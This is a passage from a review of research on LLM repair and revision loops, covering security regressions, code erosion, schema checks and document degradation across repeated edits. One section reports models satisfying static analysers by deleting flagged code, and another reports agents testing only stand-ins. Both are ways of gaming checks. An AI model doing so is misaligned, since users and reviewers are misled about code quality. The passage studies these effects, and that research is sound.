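The paper's main result is a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but it doesn't show how this figure was calculated. The starting programs had no vulnerabilities, so the percentage must be measured from a later round. The averages per program are clearer, rising from 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds to 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three.

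Some of the security flaws followed directly from the request. When asked for speed, the model removed the bounds checks from a memory function in the first round. By the seventh, it had written its own memory pool, which could use memory after freeing it. When only asked to improve a database program, the model simplified the queries in the second round and removed the standard protection against SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands through user input.

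Requests for better security did the least harm, and 27% of those rounds left the program more secure. Most of these gains came in the first three rounds, when the model added missing input checks and error handling. In later rounds it tended to overcomplicate the code, for example by replacing standard cryptographic functions with its own, and the new faults outweighed the gains.

The study tested one model from 2024 on ten programs. The model received no failure reports, so it was changing working code rather than repairing faults. In the fix-and-break model, the batch starts at q = 1, where any break rate above zero lowers the total. New features also add code, which creates more places for faults. A human programmer adding the same features might have introduced some too, but the study didn't make that comparison. It shows that unchecked revision can make secure code insecure, but provides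 little evidence about loops that repair reported errors.

Running a static analyser between rounds can fail to keep code secure. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) cites a study by Yi Chen and colleagues in which 43.7% of GPT-4o's revision chains contained more vulnerabilities than the original code. When Chen's team let a static analyser decide which revisions to accept, the rate of what they call latent degradation rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, the analyser's rules missed cases in which the model had removed defensive code.

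### Repairing configuration files with a security checker

Agyekum and Santos studied a loop that gives the model security findings as errors to fix. Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote each file from one of 458 descriptions, using Terraform, a language for describing the servers, storage and permissions that a cloud provider should set up. One validator checked the syntax, and another, Checkov, checked security rules, 30 of which the researchers tracked. The loop sent errors back to the model for up to five repairs. The researchers tested 15 combinations of prompt, model and randomness setting, which produced 5,968 usable runs.

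The loop raised the average pass rate on the security checks it measured from 73.2% for the first versions to 83.4% after four repairs. The average then fell slightly to 82.6% after the fifth repair. These averages cover different sets of files because runs drop out as they succeed.

Within a run, a check that had passed could fail after the next repair. The researchers call this a security regression, and they counted it in two ways because one file often defines several resources and Checkov applies the same check to each. Suppose the check tests whether a storage bucket is encrypted. The loose count records a regression if at least one bucket passed before the repair and at least one fails after it. The strict count records one only if every bucket passed before and every bucket fails after. The table applies both counts to a file with two buckets.

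| Bucket A, before and after | Bucket B, before and after | Loose count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted, unencrypted | Encrypted, unencrypted | Regression | Regression |
| Encrypted, encrypted | Encrypted, unencrypted | Regression | None |
| Encrypted, encrypted | Absent, unencrypted | Regression | None |
| Encrypted, encrypted | Unencrypted, unencrypted | Regression | None |

The loose count includes a regression in the last row, although nothing changed there. The strict count omits the loss of a bucket's encryption in the second row.

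At least one regression occurred in 13.8% of runs by the loose count and 3.3% by the strict one. Agyekum and Santos defend the strict figure as their main result and describe most of the difference as an artefact of files with several resources. They concede that the strict count misses partial losses, and they advise people who run such systems to act on the loose one. Some of the difference must be real damage like that in the second row, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

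Both percentages are also low because they are out of all 5,968 runs, including those in which a regression could not show up. Only 4,440 repairs had security results both before and after, so at least 1,528 runs had no such repair. Among runs that had one, the rate was at least 18.5% by the loose count and 4.4% by the strict one.

The choice of count changes other conclusions too. Access permissions were the largest group of regressions by the loose count, at 38.5%, but made up only 9.2% by the strict count, where nearly two thirds of regressions concerned networking or encryption. In one set of runs, where the prompt included relevant documentation, Mistral's loose rate was 33% to 41%, depending on the randomness setting, and Gemini's was 2% to 5%, but neither had any strict regressions. Mistral changed a median of 32 lines per repair in those runs, compared with eight for Gemini, so Mistral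 may have been rewriting whole blocks and producing more files with mixed results.

Large rewrites were the clearest warning sign. Repairs with a loosely counted regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. In 79% of the repairs with a regression, an automatic classifier attributed it to the model adding, removing or replacing whole resources, but nobody checked the classifier's decisions by hand. The error report listed only the failing checks, so the model had no list of what to preserve. The researchers propose adding the passing checks to the report but did not test this.

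Of the regressions in the loose count, 36.6% were later reversed, four fifths of them at the next repair. Agyekum and Santos also report that in 28.5% of runs some check flipped back and forth, most often a check on access permissions. This seems to conflict with their finding that only 13.8% of runs had a loosely counted regression, since a check that flips back and forth must go from pass to fail at some point. The higher figure may include pairs of versions that the regression count leaves out, such as two separated by a version with invalid syntax.

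The models date from 2024, and each configuration ran only once. The logs recorded which model wrote which file only in the runs with added documentation. The researchers describe even the 3.3% figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Erosion and verbosity

Code can also stay correct but become harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands, extend their own programs as the requirements grew. In one of the 36 problems, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text, and later has to support more languages and search by code structure. At each of the benchmark's 196 checkpoints, the agent receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation, test results or error reports.

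The researchers measured two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and goes up with every branch. Each function f gets a mass,

mass(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

and erosion is the mass of all functions with a CC above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. Take a program with ten small functions, each with a CC of 4 and 16 lines, and one large function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines. The small functions have a mass of 16 each, or 160 together, and the large one has 200, so erosion is 200 / 360, or 0.56. If new features all go into the large function until it has a CC of 40 and 225 lines, its mass becomes 600 and erosion rises to 0.79.

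Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. If a 1,000-line program has 200 duplicated lines and 150 that match a pattern, and 50 lines are in both groups, its verbosity is 0.30.

Across 15 models, erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77% of cases and verbosity in 75.5%. In a problem called "forge", Claude Opus 4.7's main() function, which runs first, grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its CC grew sevenfold. The first version used a standard library to read the user's options. The last used a hand-written loop that repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options, although one helper function would have covered them all. Such duplication accounts for nearly all the growth in verbosity. Duplication rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

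The agents' code also scored worse than human code from 473 open-source Python projects, with average erosion of 0.68 versus 0.34 and average verbosity of 0.44 versus 0.19. Erosion rose in only 53% of the human projects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the researchers chose many of the wasteful patterns by looking at what agents write. The agents also started from an empty folder, where a few additions can change the proportions quickly, whereas many of the human projects were large and established.

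Telling the agent to avoid patterns of verbose and overbuilt code reduced the level of these problems but seldom improved their trend over repeated passes. The table compares a prompt that listed those patterns with a plain prompt.

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt | Erosion, quality prompt | Checkpoints fully solved, plain prompt | Checkpoints fully solved, quality prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
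| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With the quality prompt, only GPT-5.4's code improved from start to finish. The cleaner programs solved no more checkpoints than the others, and GPT-5.5's solved far fewer. If erosion were the main reason that agents fail later checkpoints, reducing it should have helped. The prompt may have done harm in some other way, so this result doesn't rule out erosion as the main cause, but nobody has yet shown that a lower erosion score makes an agent's code easier to extend. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI functions in which complexity measures gave little information once the researchers accounted for size.

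Some newer models erode their code less than their predecessors, but others erode it more. Average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. In October 2026, *Beyond Passing Tests* ran the benchmark on 13 later or different models and found that models that solved more long programming tasks eroded their code much less (a correlation of −0.97). Three open models scored near the worst on both measures, which probably makes the correlation stronger than it would be among the leading models alone.

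### Whether working features survive later changes

A more direct sign of maintainable code is that old features keep working when someone adds new ones. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks in 34 existing software projects. Each task adds requirements in two to eight stages. In a drawing program, for example, a user first asks for connected shapes and later asks for the connectors to reroute when a shape moves. If a connector doesn't reroute, the user reports the failure. The agent gets at most two such corrections per stage, and the tests for all earlier requirements still apply.

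The researchers ran 12 models in three ways, with the same final tests each time. The table shows the share of tasks in which everything worked at the end.

| Model | All requirements at once | In stages | In stages, with failure reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
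| All 12 models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

Failure reports raised final success by 12.5 points on average and increased token use by 47% per run. But when a stage failed its tests, the agent got it fully working within two corrections only 15.4% of the time. Even when the agent fixed the requirement in question, another stated requirement was still unmet in 20.9% of cases. A stage that is still broken after those corrections can recover during work on a later request, which may be why final success rose as much as it did.

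Of the requirements that had worked and were tested again, 11.4% failed. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash both completed 70.5% of tasks, but V4 repaired about twice the share of failed stages (a higher f in the fix-and-break model), while V4.1 broke less of what already worked (a lower b).

These are mostly 2026 models working on real projects, so the results reflect current practice better than those from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. Incomplete repairs and regressions still kept agents from finishing tasks, often because the agents tested their work inadequately. In 75.3% of failed runs, the agent either never tried the feature the way a user would reach it or tested only a helper or a stand-in. In one case, an internal merge routine passed the agent's test while the live service kept using the old behaviour.

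### When the checker also keeps the score

Many studies of repair loops use the same program to guide the repairs and to judge the result. *Beyond Passing Tests* shows how misleading this can be in an experiment with two conditions. In one, a model revised its code up to three times using reports from three static analysers, and the loop kept a revision only if it passed the visible tests and had fewer findings. In the other, the model wrote four separate versions, and the best one was chosen using the analysers and visible tests. Both conditions used at most four model calls. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.5. The first two rows count issues with a tool that includes the three analysers' reports, and the other rows don't use those reports.

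| Measure | One attempt | Best of four | Analyser loop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Programs with a security issue | 42.7% | 31.2% | 13.8% |
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 |
| Programs both correct and secure when tested | 74.9% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Complexity per function (lower is better) | 7.7 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Readability score from an AI judge (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

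After the loop, the analysers flagged two thirds fewer security issues, but the share of programs that passed security tests rose by only five percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The loop's code was also slightly more complex than the best of four, and the judge rated it lower for all four models in the experiment. On one older set of exercises, Opus 5.5's correctness fell from 96.4% to 90.2% after the loop, even though each revision had to pass the visible tests. There was no such loss on contest problems published after the model was trained.

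A model can satisfy an analyser without improving the code, often most easily by deleting the code it flags. The review cites a case in which practically empty output received a perfect maintainability score. In another study, human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had satisfied CodeQL, a widely used security analyser.

The same doubt applies to the configuration study's rise from 73.2% to 83.4%, because Checkov both guided those repairs and scored them. The regressions in that study are more believable, since they went against what the loop rewarded. SlopCodeBench avoids this problem because its agents never saw the erosion and verbosity scores.

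Few researchers have looked for this kind of side effect. Of the 628 studies that *Beyond Passing Tests* covers, only 70 measured any quality, other than correctness, that they weren't trying to improve. Among studies of loops driven by tools, 12 of 124 did so, and among studies of self-critique, one of 17 did. For about three in ten of the techniques, the studies didn't report the effect on correctness.

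The review has weaknesses. Its only author works for a software company, and a language model did the initial screening and extracted the data. An independent coder disagreed with about a fifth of the review's judgments about whether a technique had helped or harmed. The count of 70 could be off by a fair margin, but side effects would still not be well studied unless the true number were several times higher.

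## Whether schema checks and retries give correct structured files

Security and maintainability are hard to check automatically, but a program can easily check the form of a JSON file against a schema, which lists the fields the file must contain and the kind of value each may hold. Repair loops should therefore be good at producing valid files. A valid file can still contain incorrect values, as the ledger with the wrong rent showed.

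### Two ways to get a valid file

One way is an ordinary repair loop with the schema in the prompt.

The alternative, constrained decoding, prevents errors of form while the model is writing. Software first turns the schema into an automaton, which keeps track of what may legally come next at each point in the file. Before each token, it sets the probability of every illegal token to zero and scales up the rest. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, a legal token's new probability is

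p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all legal tokens)

Suppose an amount has to be a number, but the model gives 80% probability to a quotation mark, which would start a string, 15% to 900 and 5% to 9000. The software rules out the quotation mark, so 900 rises to 75% and 9000 to 25%. The field will now certainly hold a number, but the model is still three times as likely to write 900 as 9000.

The ledger from earlier shows how a retry works. Suppose the lease uses a decimal comma and gives the rent as 900,00. The model copies it as a string:

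```
{"date": "2026-03-01", "debit": "A2", "credit": "A1", "amount": "900,00"}
```

The validator reports the place and the fault:

```
entries[0].amount: '900,00' is not of type 'number'
```

The model returns a corrected entry, which passes:

```
{"date": "2026-03-01", "debit": "A2", "credit": "A1", "amount": 900.00}
```

But this version passes too:

```
{"date": "2026-03-01", "debit": "A2", "credit": "A1", "amount": 90000}
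```

In this example, the model removed the decimal comma along with the quotation marks, changing "900,00" to 90000, so the rent is now a hundred times too high. A person could have read the right amount from the first, invalid attempt. The repaired file passes the schema check, so the loop stops with the wrong amount in place. Constrained decoding would have blocked the string at its first quotation mark, but it would also have allowed 90000.

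### What retries fix

Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, counted schema errors and repairs for nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models answered questions by listing the people, places and other entities involved, collecting facts about them, and then writing an answer. Each of these three steps had its own schema. The schemas capped free text at 250 or 400 characters, restricted some fields to fixed lists of values, and required identifiers of 3 to 31 lower-case letters, digits and underscores, starting with a letter. When a reply failed validation, the software returned it to the model with the validator's error, up to three times.

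Of 2,896 first replies, 2,192 were valid. Retries repaired 679 of the 704 that failed. The table covers all 1,126 failed replies, including failed retries.

| Kind of failure | Failed replies | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| JSON inside a code fence (lines of three backticks) | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text outside the length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier that breaks the required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| Copy of the schema instead of data | 38 | 3.4% |
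| Other | 18 | 1.6% |

Most of the problems came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which put all 475 of its first replies in code fences although the prompt told it not to. Removing the fences by program would have made 261 of them valid without another model call, slightly more than the 240 that the first retry repaired. Most of the others also contained text that was too long, but the parser stopped at the fence and reported only that the reply was not JSON, so the length error reached the model late. The model never passed 24 of the steps, and all 24 ended on a length error that had been there from the start. Verma suggests removing the fence before composing the error message, but did not test this.

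For the other eight models, retries repaired 228 of 229 failed first replies. Every retry included the error message, so the study can't show how often a fresh attempt would have done as well. A fresh attempt probably wouldn't have helped Haiku, which wrapped all 475 replies in code fences and would almost certainly have done so again.

Some of these failures occurred because the schema's length caps were too tight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept slightly exceeding them, for example with notes of 251 to 315 characters where the cap was 250. Revalidating the same replies under looser caps cut the failure rate from 15.7% to 5.6%. Shortening a note to fit a cap can also remove useful information, but Verma checked only whether replies matched the schema, not whether their content was correct.

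### Repairs of formal models, pass by pass

Engineers describe systems such as vehicles and medical devices in formal modelling languages. A 2026 review, *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, counts twelve articles that use repair loops or similar methods to generate models in these languages. LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures for each pass in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*. Four language models, including GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, turned 151 short descriptions into SysML v2, a text-based modelling language. A commercial tool that engineers use checked the results. Each repair prompt contained the description, the latest version and its errors, but no earlier attempts.

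| Repairs | Newly accepted files | Total accepted | Share of remaining failures fixed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 309 | 51.2% | – |
| 1 | 201 | 84.4% | 68% |
| 2 | 60 | 94.4% | 64% |
| 3 | 23 | 98.2% | 68% |
| 4 | 9 | 99.7% | 82% |
| 5–7 | 2 | 100.0% | – |

The last column is f in the fix-and-break model. It stayed at about two thirds for three repairs and then rose, although the last figure covers only 11 files. The remaining files seem to have been about as easy to repair as the first ones, unlike in most coding loops, perhaps because the checker always pointed to the location of the error. When an error persisted, the model had usually left the highlighted lines unchanged.

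The number of repairs was not meaningfully related to file length. However, each file described a system that someone had summarized in a paragraph, so the result may not hold for a file of 30,000 tokens.

Of the 604 first versions, 369 had correct grammar, but the checker still rejected 60 of those for reasons such as dangling references. A constraint based on grammar alone would have accepted all 60. The study did not test whether the accepted models described the right system.

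Brady (2026) makes a similar claim for XML in *Springdrift*, which describes a system for running an AI agent over weeks or months. The model writes memory records and other structured data as XML, and the system checks them against a schema and returns any errors, "which LLMs handle well". Brady prefers XML because, in his account, models often produce malformed JSON and the programs that patch it let the format drift. But his description of this component gives no counts of failures or retries and no comparison with JSON. The evidence comes from one agent that ran for 23 days with one operator, and Brady calls it anecdotal. The claim about retries is plausible, given how well they worked in the two larger studies. The case against JSON is weaker, because malformed JSON was very rare in Verma's short replies once the fences were gone.

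### Valid files with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scored the values in each model's output as well as the format. All 21 models passed its JSON checks more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. The researchers also tried constrained decoding with three models on 115 tasks based on audio. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pass rate rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, but its share of correct values rose only from 23.7% to 27.0%. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on both measures with constrained decoding. Constrained decoding shouldn't by itself produce invalid JSON, so rejected schemas or unfinished replies may explain GPT-5.4's lower pass rate.

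Constrained decoding produced only a small gain in correctness for tool calls, where a model chooses a function and fills in its arguments. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), it raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls with valid form by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. The Llama and Mistral models tested already wrote valid calls every time, and the constraint didn't change their accuracy.

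*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that five small models followed their schemas 79% to 93% of the time without constrained decoding and 100% of the time with it. Constrained decoding fixed numbers written as strings and missing or misplaced fields, but not failures to follow instructions about the content.

The method that produces more valid output is sometimes less accurate. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) had four open models answer 20 questions about Java programs by querying Joern, a code analysis tool. In one method, the model wrote the query in Joern's specialized language. In the other, it filled in a small JSON form, and ordinary code turned the form into a query. Both methods allowed up to three attempts and returned any errors to the model. The table shows percentages of 60 trials.

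| Model | Own query, ran | Own query, correct | JSON form, ran | JSON form, correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 98.3 | 43.3 | 100.0 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100.0 | 31.7 | 65.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 35.0 |

The small models often failed to fill in the form properly, but they still got slightly more correct results with it than by writing their own queries. Nearly all the queries they wrote ran, but more than two thirds returned the wrong result. A loop that retries only after an error would not have retried those queries. The large models' own queries already ran, but using the form still made their results substantially more accurate. Narasimhan attributes this to the smaller range of outputs, which leaves the model fewer ways to go wrong. These are older open models, so current ones may be much better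 at both filling in the form and writing queries.

### Files cut off by the output limit

A long file may not fit in one reply. Kramer, Mathur and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Leveraging Generative AI to Enhance Synthea Module Development*. Synthea is an open-source program that generates records of imaginary patients. It models each disease with a module, which is a JSON file of states (such as a symptom, a test or a prescription) and rules for moving between them. The researchers had three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, write a module for hyperthyroidism, an overactive thyroid.

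The background, reference manual and examples took up about 50,000 tokens, which fitted in the models' context windows of 128,000 to a million tokens. But replies were limited to 4,096 tokens for GPT-4o and 8,192 for the other two models. The researchers asked for the whole module on a single line to save space, but some replies still broke off in the middle of a word or number. The software then prompted the model to continue. Joining the parts often gave invalid JSON because the second part repeated some of the first or left a gap, so the researchers wrote functions to splice them.

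A bad join can also go unnoticed. If a reply ends at `"amount": 90` and the continuation starts the number again with `900}`, joining them gives `"amount": 90900}`. The parser accepts this, and nothing in the file shows the break.

Once a module was complete, the loop ran custom tests for structural faults, such as states that no patient could reach or probabilities that did not add up to 100%. Claude then scored the module against a numbered list of medical requirements and suggested changes. Each repair prompt listed up to ten of the lowest-scoring problems in random order. Kramer and colleagues thought a longer list would overwhelm the model, but they report no comparison with other batch sizes.

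The Claude and Gemini modules' scores rose to nearly 100% over ten iterations. A Synthea expert then found that neither module was ready for use. Gemini's had missing transitions, and Claude's failed to match the beginnings and ends of some medical visits. Both contained invented medical codes. Such codes can have the right format, so checking them requires looking them up in the official list.

The files also grew as the models met more requirements. Claude's module went from 72 states to 109 by the fifth iteration, so a file that fitted in one reply at first could become too long for one during repair.

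Current output limits remove most of this difficulty. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can write 128,000 tokens per reply, 16 to 31 times as much as the models in the Synthea study, so modules of that size would no longer need splicing. Developers can still set a lower cap. In August 2026, Verma capped the Anthropic models at 4,096 tokens, and one reply from Claude Sonnet 5 used all of them but came back empty, probably because the model spent them on reasoning before it began the JSON.

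### Long files that fit within the limit

A model with room for a long file may still write it incorrectly. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on reading 35 PDF documents and filling in JSON files. Two models each came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and they included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model had one attempt per document, and an invalid file counted as having every field wrong.

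| Documents | Fields in schema | Tokens in a correct file | Valid files | Fields correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 900 | 67% | 56.3% |
| Résumés | 31 | 3,200 | 62% | 18.4% |
| Sports results | 12 | 3,400 | 90% | 12.5% |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 24,400 | 0% | 0.0% |
| Research papers | 16 | 25,400 | 39% | 20.8% |

The credit agreements were the longest documents but needed the shortest files. Every failure on them came from the Claude models, which rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages, while the other four models produced valid files every time. The models did much worse on the two kinds of document that needed long files. With only five schemas, the study can't separate the effect of a long output from that of a complicated schema. But output length doesn't fully explain the results, because research papers and financial reports needed files of similar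 length and had very different results.

The 0% for financial reports overstates how badly the model did. Of the 42 attempts, 20 failed because of a comma before a closing brace, which strict JSON parsers reject. A program could remove these commas, and a parser's error message would show where they are. In another 19, the model returned nothing. The study allowed no retries, so it doesn't show how many of these files a repair loop could have fixed. It also doesn't show how many correct values they contained.

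Nine in ten sports files were valid, but the sports group had the lowest score of any group with valid files. This was partly because an error in the structure of a list could lose the model all credit for that list, even if most of its values were right.

Ferguson and colleagues then repeated the test with each company's own constrained decoding, and the share of valid files fell from 51% to 37%. The companies support only some features of the schema language, and all three rejected the résumé schema. This accounted for 26 of the 30 valid files lost. In the earlier test without the constraint, the schema was only text in the prompt, and most of the résumé files were valid.

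The main problem with constrained decoding in this test was that it rejected the résumé schema, which the models could handle without it. Over all six models, the percentages imply that the number of correct fields fell from 844 to about 608. The résumés had contributed 240 correct fields, so the rejection accounts for the entire net loss. The researchers also suggest that constrained decoding can make the content worse, since the model has to satisfy the grammar while it works out the values. This may have harmed some answers, but the scores moved in both directions. GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while its score on research papers rose from zero to 32.3% and GPT-5.2's rose from 6.2% to 51.0%.

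### Training models to follow schemas

Model makers can also train models to make fewer errors of form. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 schemas from public sources and tested whether models could follow a complex schema, obey formatting rules written in plain English, and escape special characters. Escaping means adding backslashes so that, for example, a quotation mark inside a string doesn't end the string. GPT-4o passed 61.1% of the tests.

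The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning. The model wrote several answers for each schema, a validator and a second model scored them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. A pass-or-fail score gave the model too little to learn from, so the validator gave partial credit for the share of the text that was correct. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on example answers. The last two columns show how many questions the model answered correctly when it had to reply in JSON.

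| Model | Complex schemas | Formatting rules | Escaping | Overall | School mathematics | General knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 61.6% | 37.1% | 61.1% | 97.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 33.1% | 12.0% | 36.5% | 95.9% | 71.8% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 74.6% | 46.6% | 60.6% | 60.6% | 89.5% | 67.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 78.7% | 69.9% | 79.7% | 90.9% | 70.7% |

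Reinforcement learning more than doubled a small model's overall score, raising it well above GPT-4o's. The test schemas came from the same collection as the training schemas, so the gain may be smaller on other schemas. But the model's score also rose from 24.1% to 70.1% on a separate test of JSON tool calls.

Both kinds of training improved the form of the output but made the model less accurate on some problems. Reinforcement learning lowered its score on school mathematics problems by five percentage points, though it raised the score slightly on a harder set. Fine-tuning on examples lowered accuracy more, including a drop from 85.6% to 63.8% on the harder problems. The schema tests alone would not have revealed this, because the model only had to fill the fields with made-up data.

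## Whether documents survive repeated rewriting

When a model rewrites a whole file, it may alter parts that nobody asked it to change. A schema check can confirm that every ledger entry has an amount, but not that the last edit left the amount unchanged. Measuring this damage would normally require a reference copy of exactly what the file should contain after each edit, and usually none exists. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Microsoft researchers published in April 2026, avoids the need for these copies by asking the model to undo each edit.

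### An edit and its inverse

For example, an experimenter might instruct the model to split an accounting ledger into a separate file for each expense category, noting each entry's original position. The inverse instruction would be to merge the files and restore the original order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the experimenter can count any missing or altered entry as the model's error without needing a correct copy of the split files.

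If s is the original document and M is the model, then

t = M(s, edit)

s₁ = M(t, inverse edit)

score = sim(s, s₁)

where sim runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the original content survives. The next round trip starts from s₁, errors included, and usually uses a different edit. After ten round trips, or 20 interactions, the score still compares the result with the original s.

Every interaction was a new session containing only the instruction and the current files, as in a repair loop that sends only the latest version. The input therefore stayed about the same length. The documents had 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the researchers added 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors (related documents that the edit did not concern). The total of about 15,000 tokens is an eighth of GPT-4o's 128,000-token window and 1.5% of a million-token one, so a full window can't explain the losses.

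The benchmark covers 52 kinds of document, including Python code, recipes, music notation and crystallography files, with six real examples of most kinds. For each kind, the researchers wrote a parser that breaks the document into elements, such as the entries of a ledger, and compares their content, ignoring harmless differences in spacing or quotation marks. They also checked that removing K of a document's N elements never gave a score above 1 − K/N, so a ledger that lost 10 of its 100 entries could score at most 0.90.

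General measures of similarity would have been poor substitutes for the parsers. The best one the researchers tried, GPT-5.4's ratings of how well the two versions matched, had a correlation of 0.63 with the parsers' scores, and only 0.47 when the versions were of similar length. Model judges tended to overrate documents that looked right but had serious errors. A developer who asks a model whether a long file is still intact should expect the same tendency.

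### How much survived 20 interactions

The researchers tested 19 models. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content by the end. Microsoft puts the loss for individual strong models at roughly 19% to 34%. Models were improving quickly. The tested version of GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the content, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, kept 71.5%.

Python was the exception, with an average loss of less than 1%. The models had no tests to run in the main experiment, so a validator can't explain this. They may be better at handling code because it is easy to check automatically and therefore easy to train on. The advantage didn't extend to every machine-readable format. After a single round trip, GPT-5.2 scored 95.6% on code and configuration files and 91.5% on structured records, which include ledgers. It did best on science and engineering files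 (97.3%) and worst on everyday documents such as recipes (89.9%). Repetitive, number-heavy documents generally survived better than prose, but these differences were modest.

The table shows the percentage of content that four OpenAI models kept, with two variations on the main test.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 | After 20, no distractors | After 20, with tools |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
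| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 77.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 74.5 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 |

Distractors had little effect after one round trip. Without them, GPT-5.4 kept 94.7%, a difference of 0.4 points, and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse. By the tenth round trip, the difference for GPT-5.4 had grown to 6.3 points, so a test with a single edit would have missed most of this effect. Removing the distractors also shortened the input by roughly two thirds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of irrelevant content from that of length.

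Giving the four models tools lowered their final scores by about six points on average. They could read, write and delete files and run Python, with up to 25 calls per edit, and they processed two to five times as many input tokens as they did without tools. Distractors can't explain the drop, because the prompt in this version listed only the names of the files, and the models opened no more than about a fifth of the distractors. The models could use the tools to write their own checks, but they got no feedback on whether they had preserved the content.

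The researchers also extended the test to 100 interactions by repeating the same edits. The losses slowed but continued, with GPT-5.4 falling to 58.7% and GPT-4.1 to 33.3%.

### Document size and repetition together

To test the effect of size, the researchers took one document of about 10,000 tokens from each of five fields, including accounting and spreadsheets, and cut each down to five smaller sizes. They removed entries in proportion, so that a small ledger had the same mix of categories as the large one. GPT-5.4 then made the same edits to all six sizes, without distractors or tools. The table shows the percentage of content it kept.

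| Document size in tokens | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 97.3 | 95.9 | 91.4 |
| 2,000 | 98.4 | 91.9 | 89.9 |
| 4,000 | 94.1 | 83.1 | 79.0 |
| 6,000 | 98.7 | 84.0 | 72.3 |
| 8,000 | 94.1 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| 10,000 | 90.1 | 72.2 | 59.9 |

The gap between the smallest and largest documents grew from 7 points after one round trip to almost 32 points after ten. The researchers estimate that each additional 1,000 tokens led to the loss of about 0.7% of the content after two interactions and 3.6% after 20.

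The larger documents lost a larger share of their content, so GPT-5.4 must have handled each entry less reliably when there were more of them. Having more places for an error wouldn't by itself lower the score, because the score is a share of the content. A model that damaged one entry in every hundred would score the same on large and small ledgers. The drop appeared at 10,000 tokens, far below the lengths at which recent models begin to miss items in needle tests. But these edits, unlike needle tests, can require the model to write out the whole document. Input and output grew together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the harm.

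Each row is based on only five documents, and the early scores are uneven. The 6,000-token documents scored best after one round trip and third worst after ten. The trend over 20 interactions is clear, but the figures for any one size are rough.

### Rare large failures

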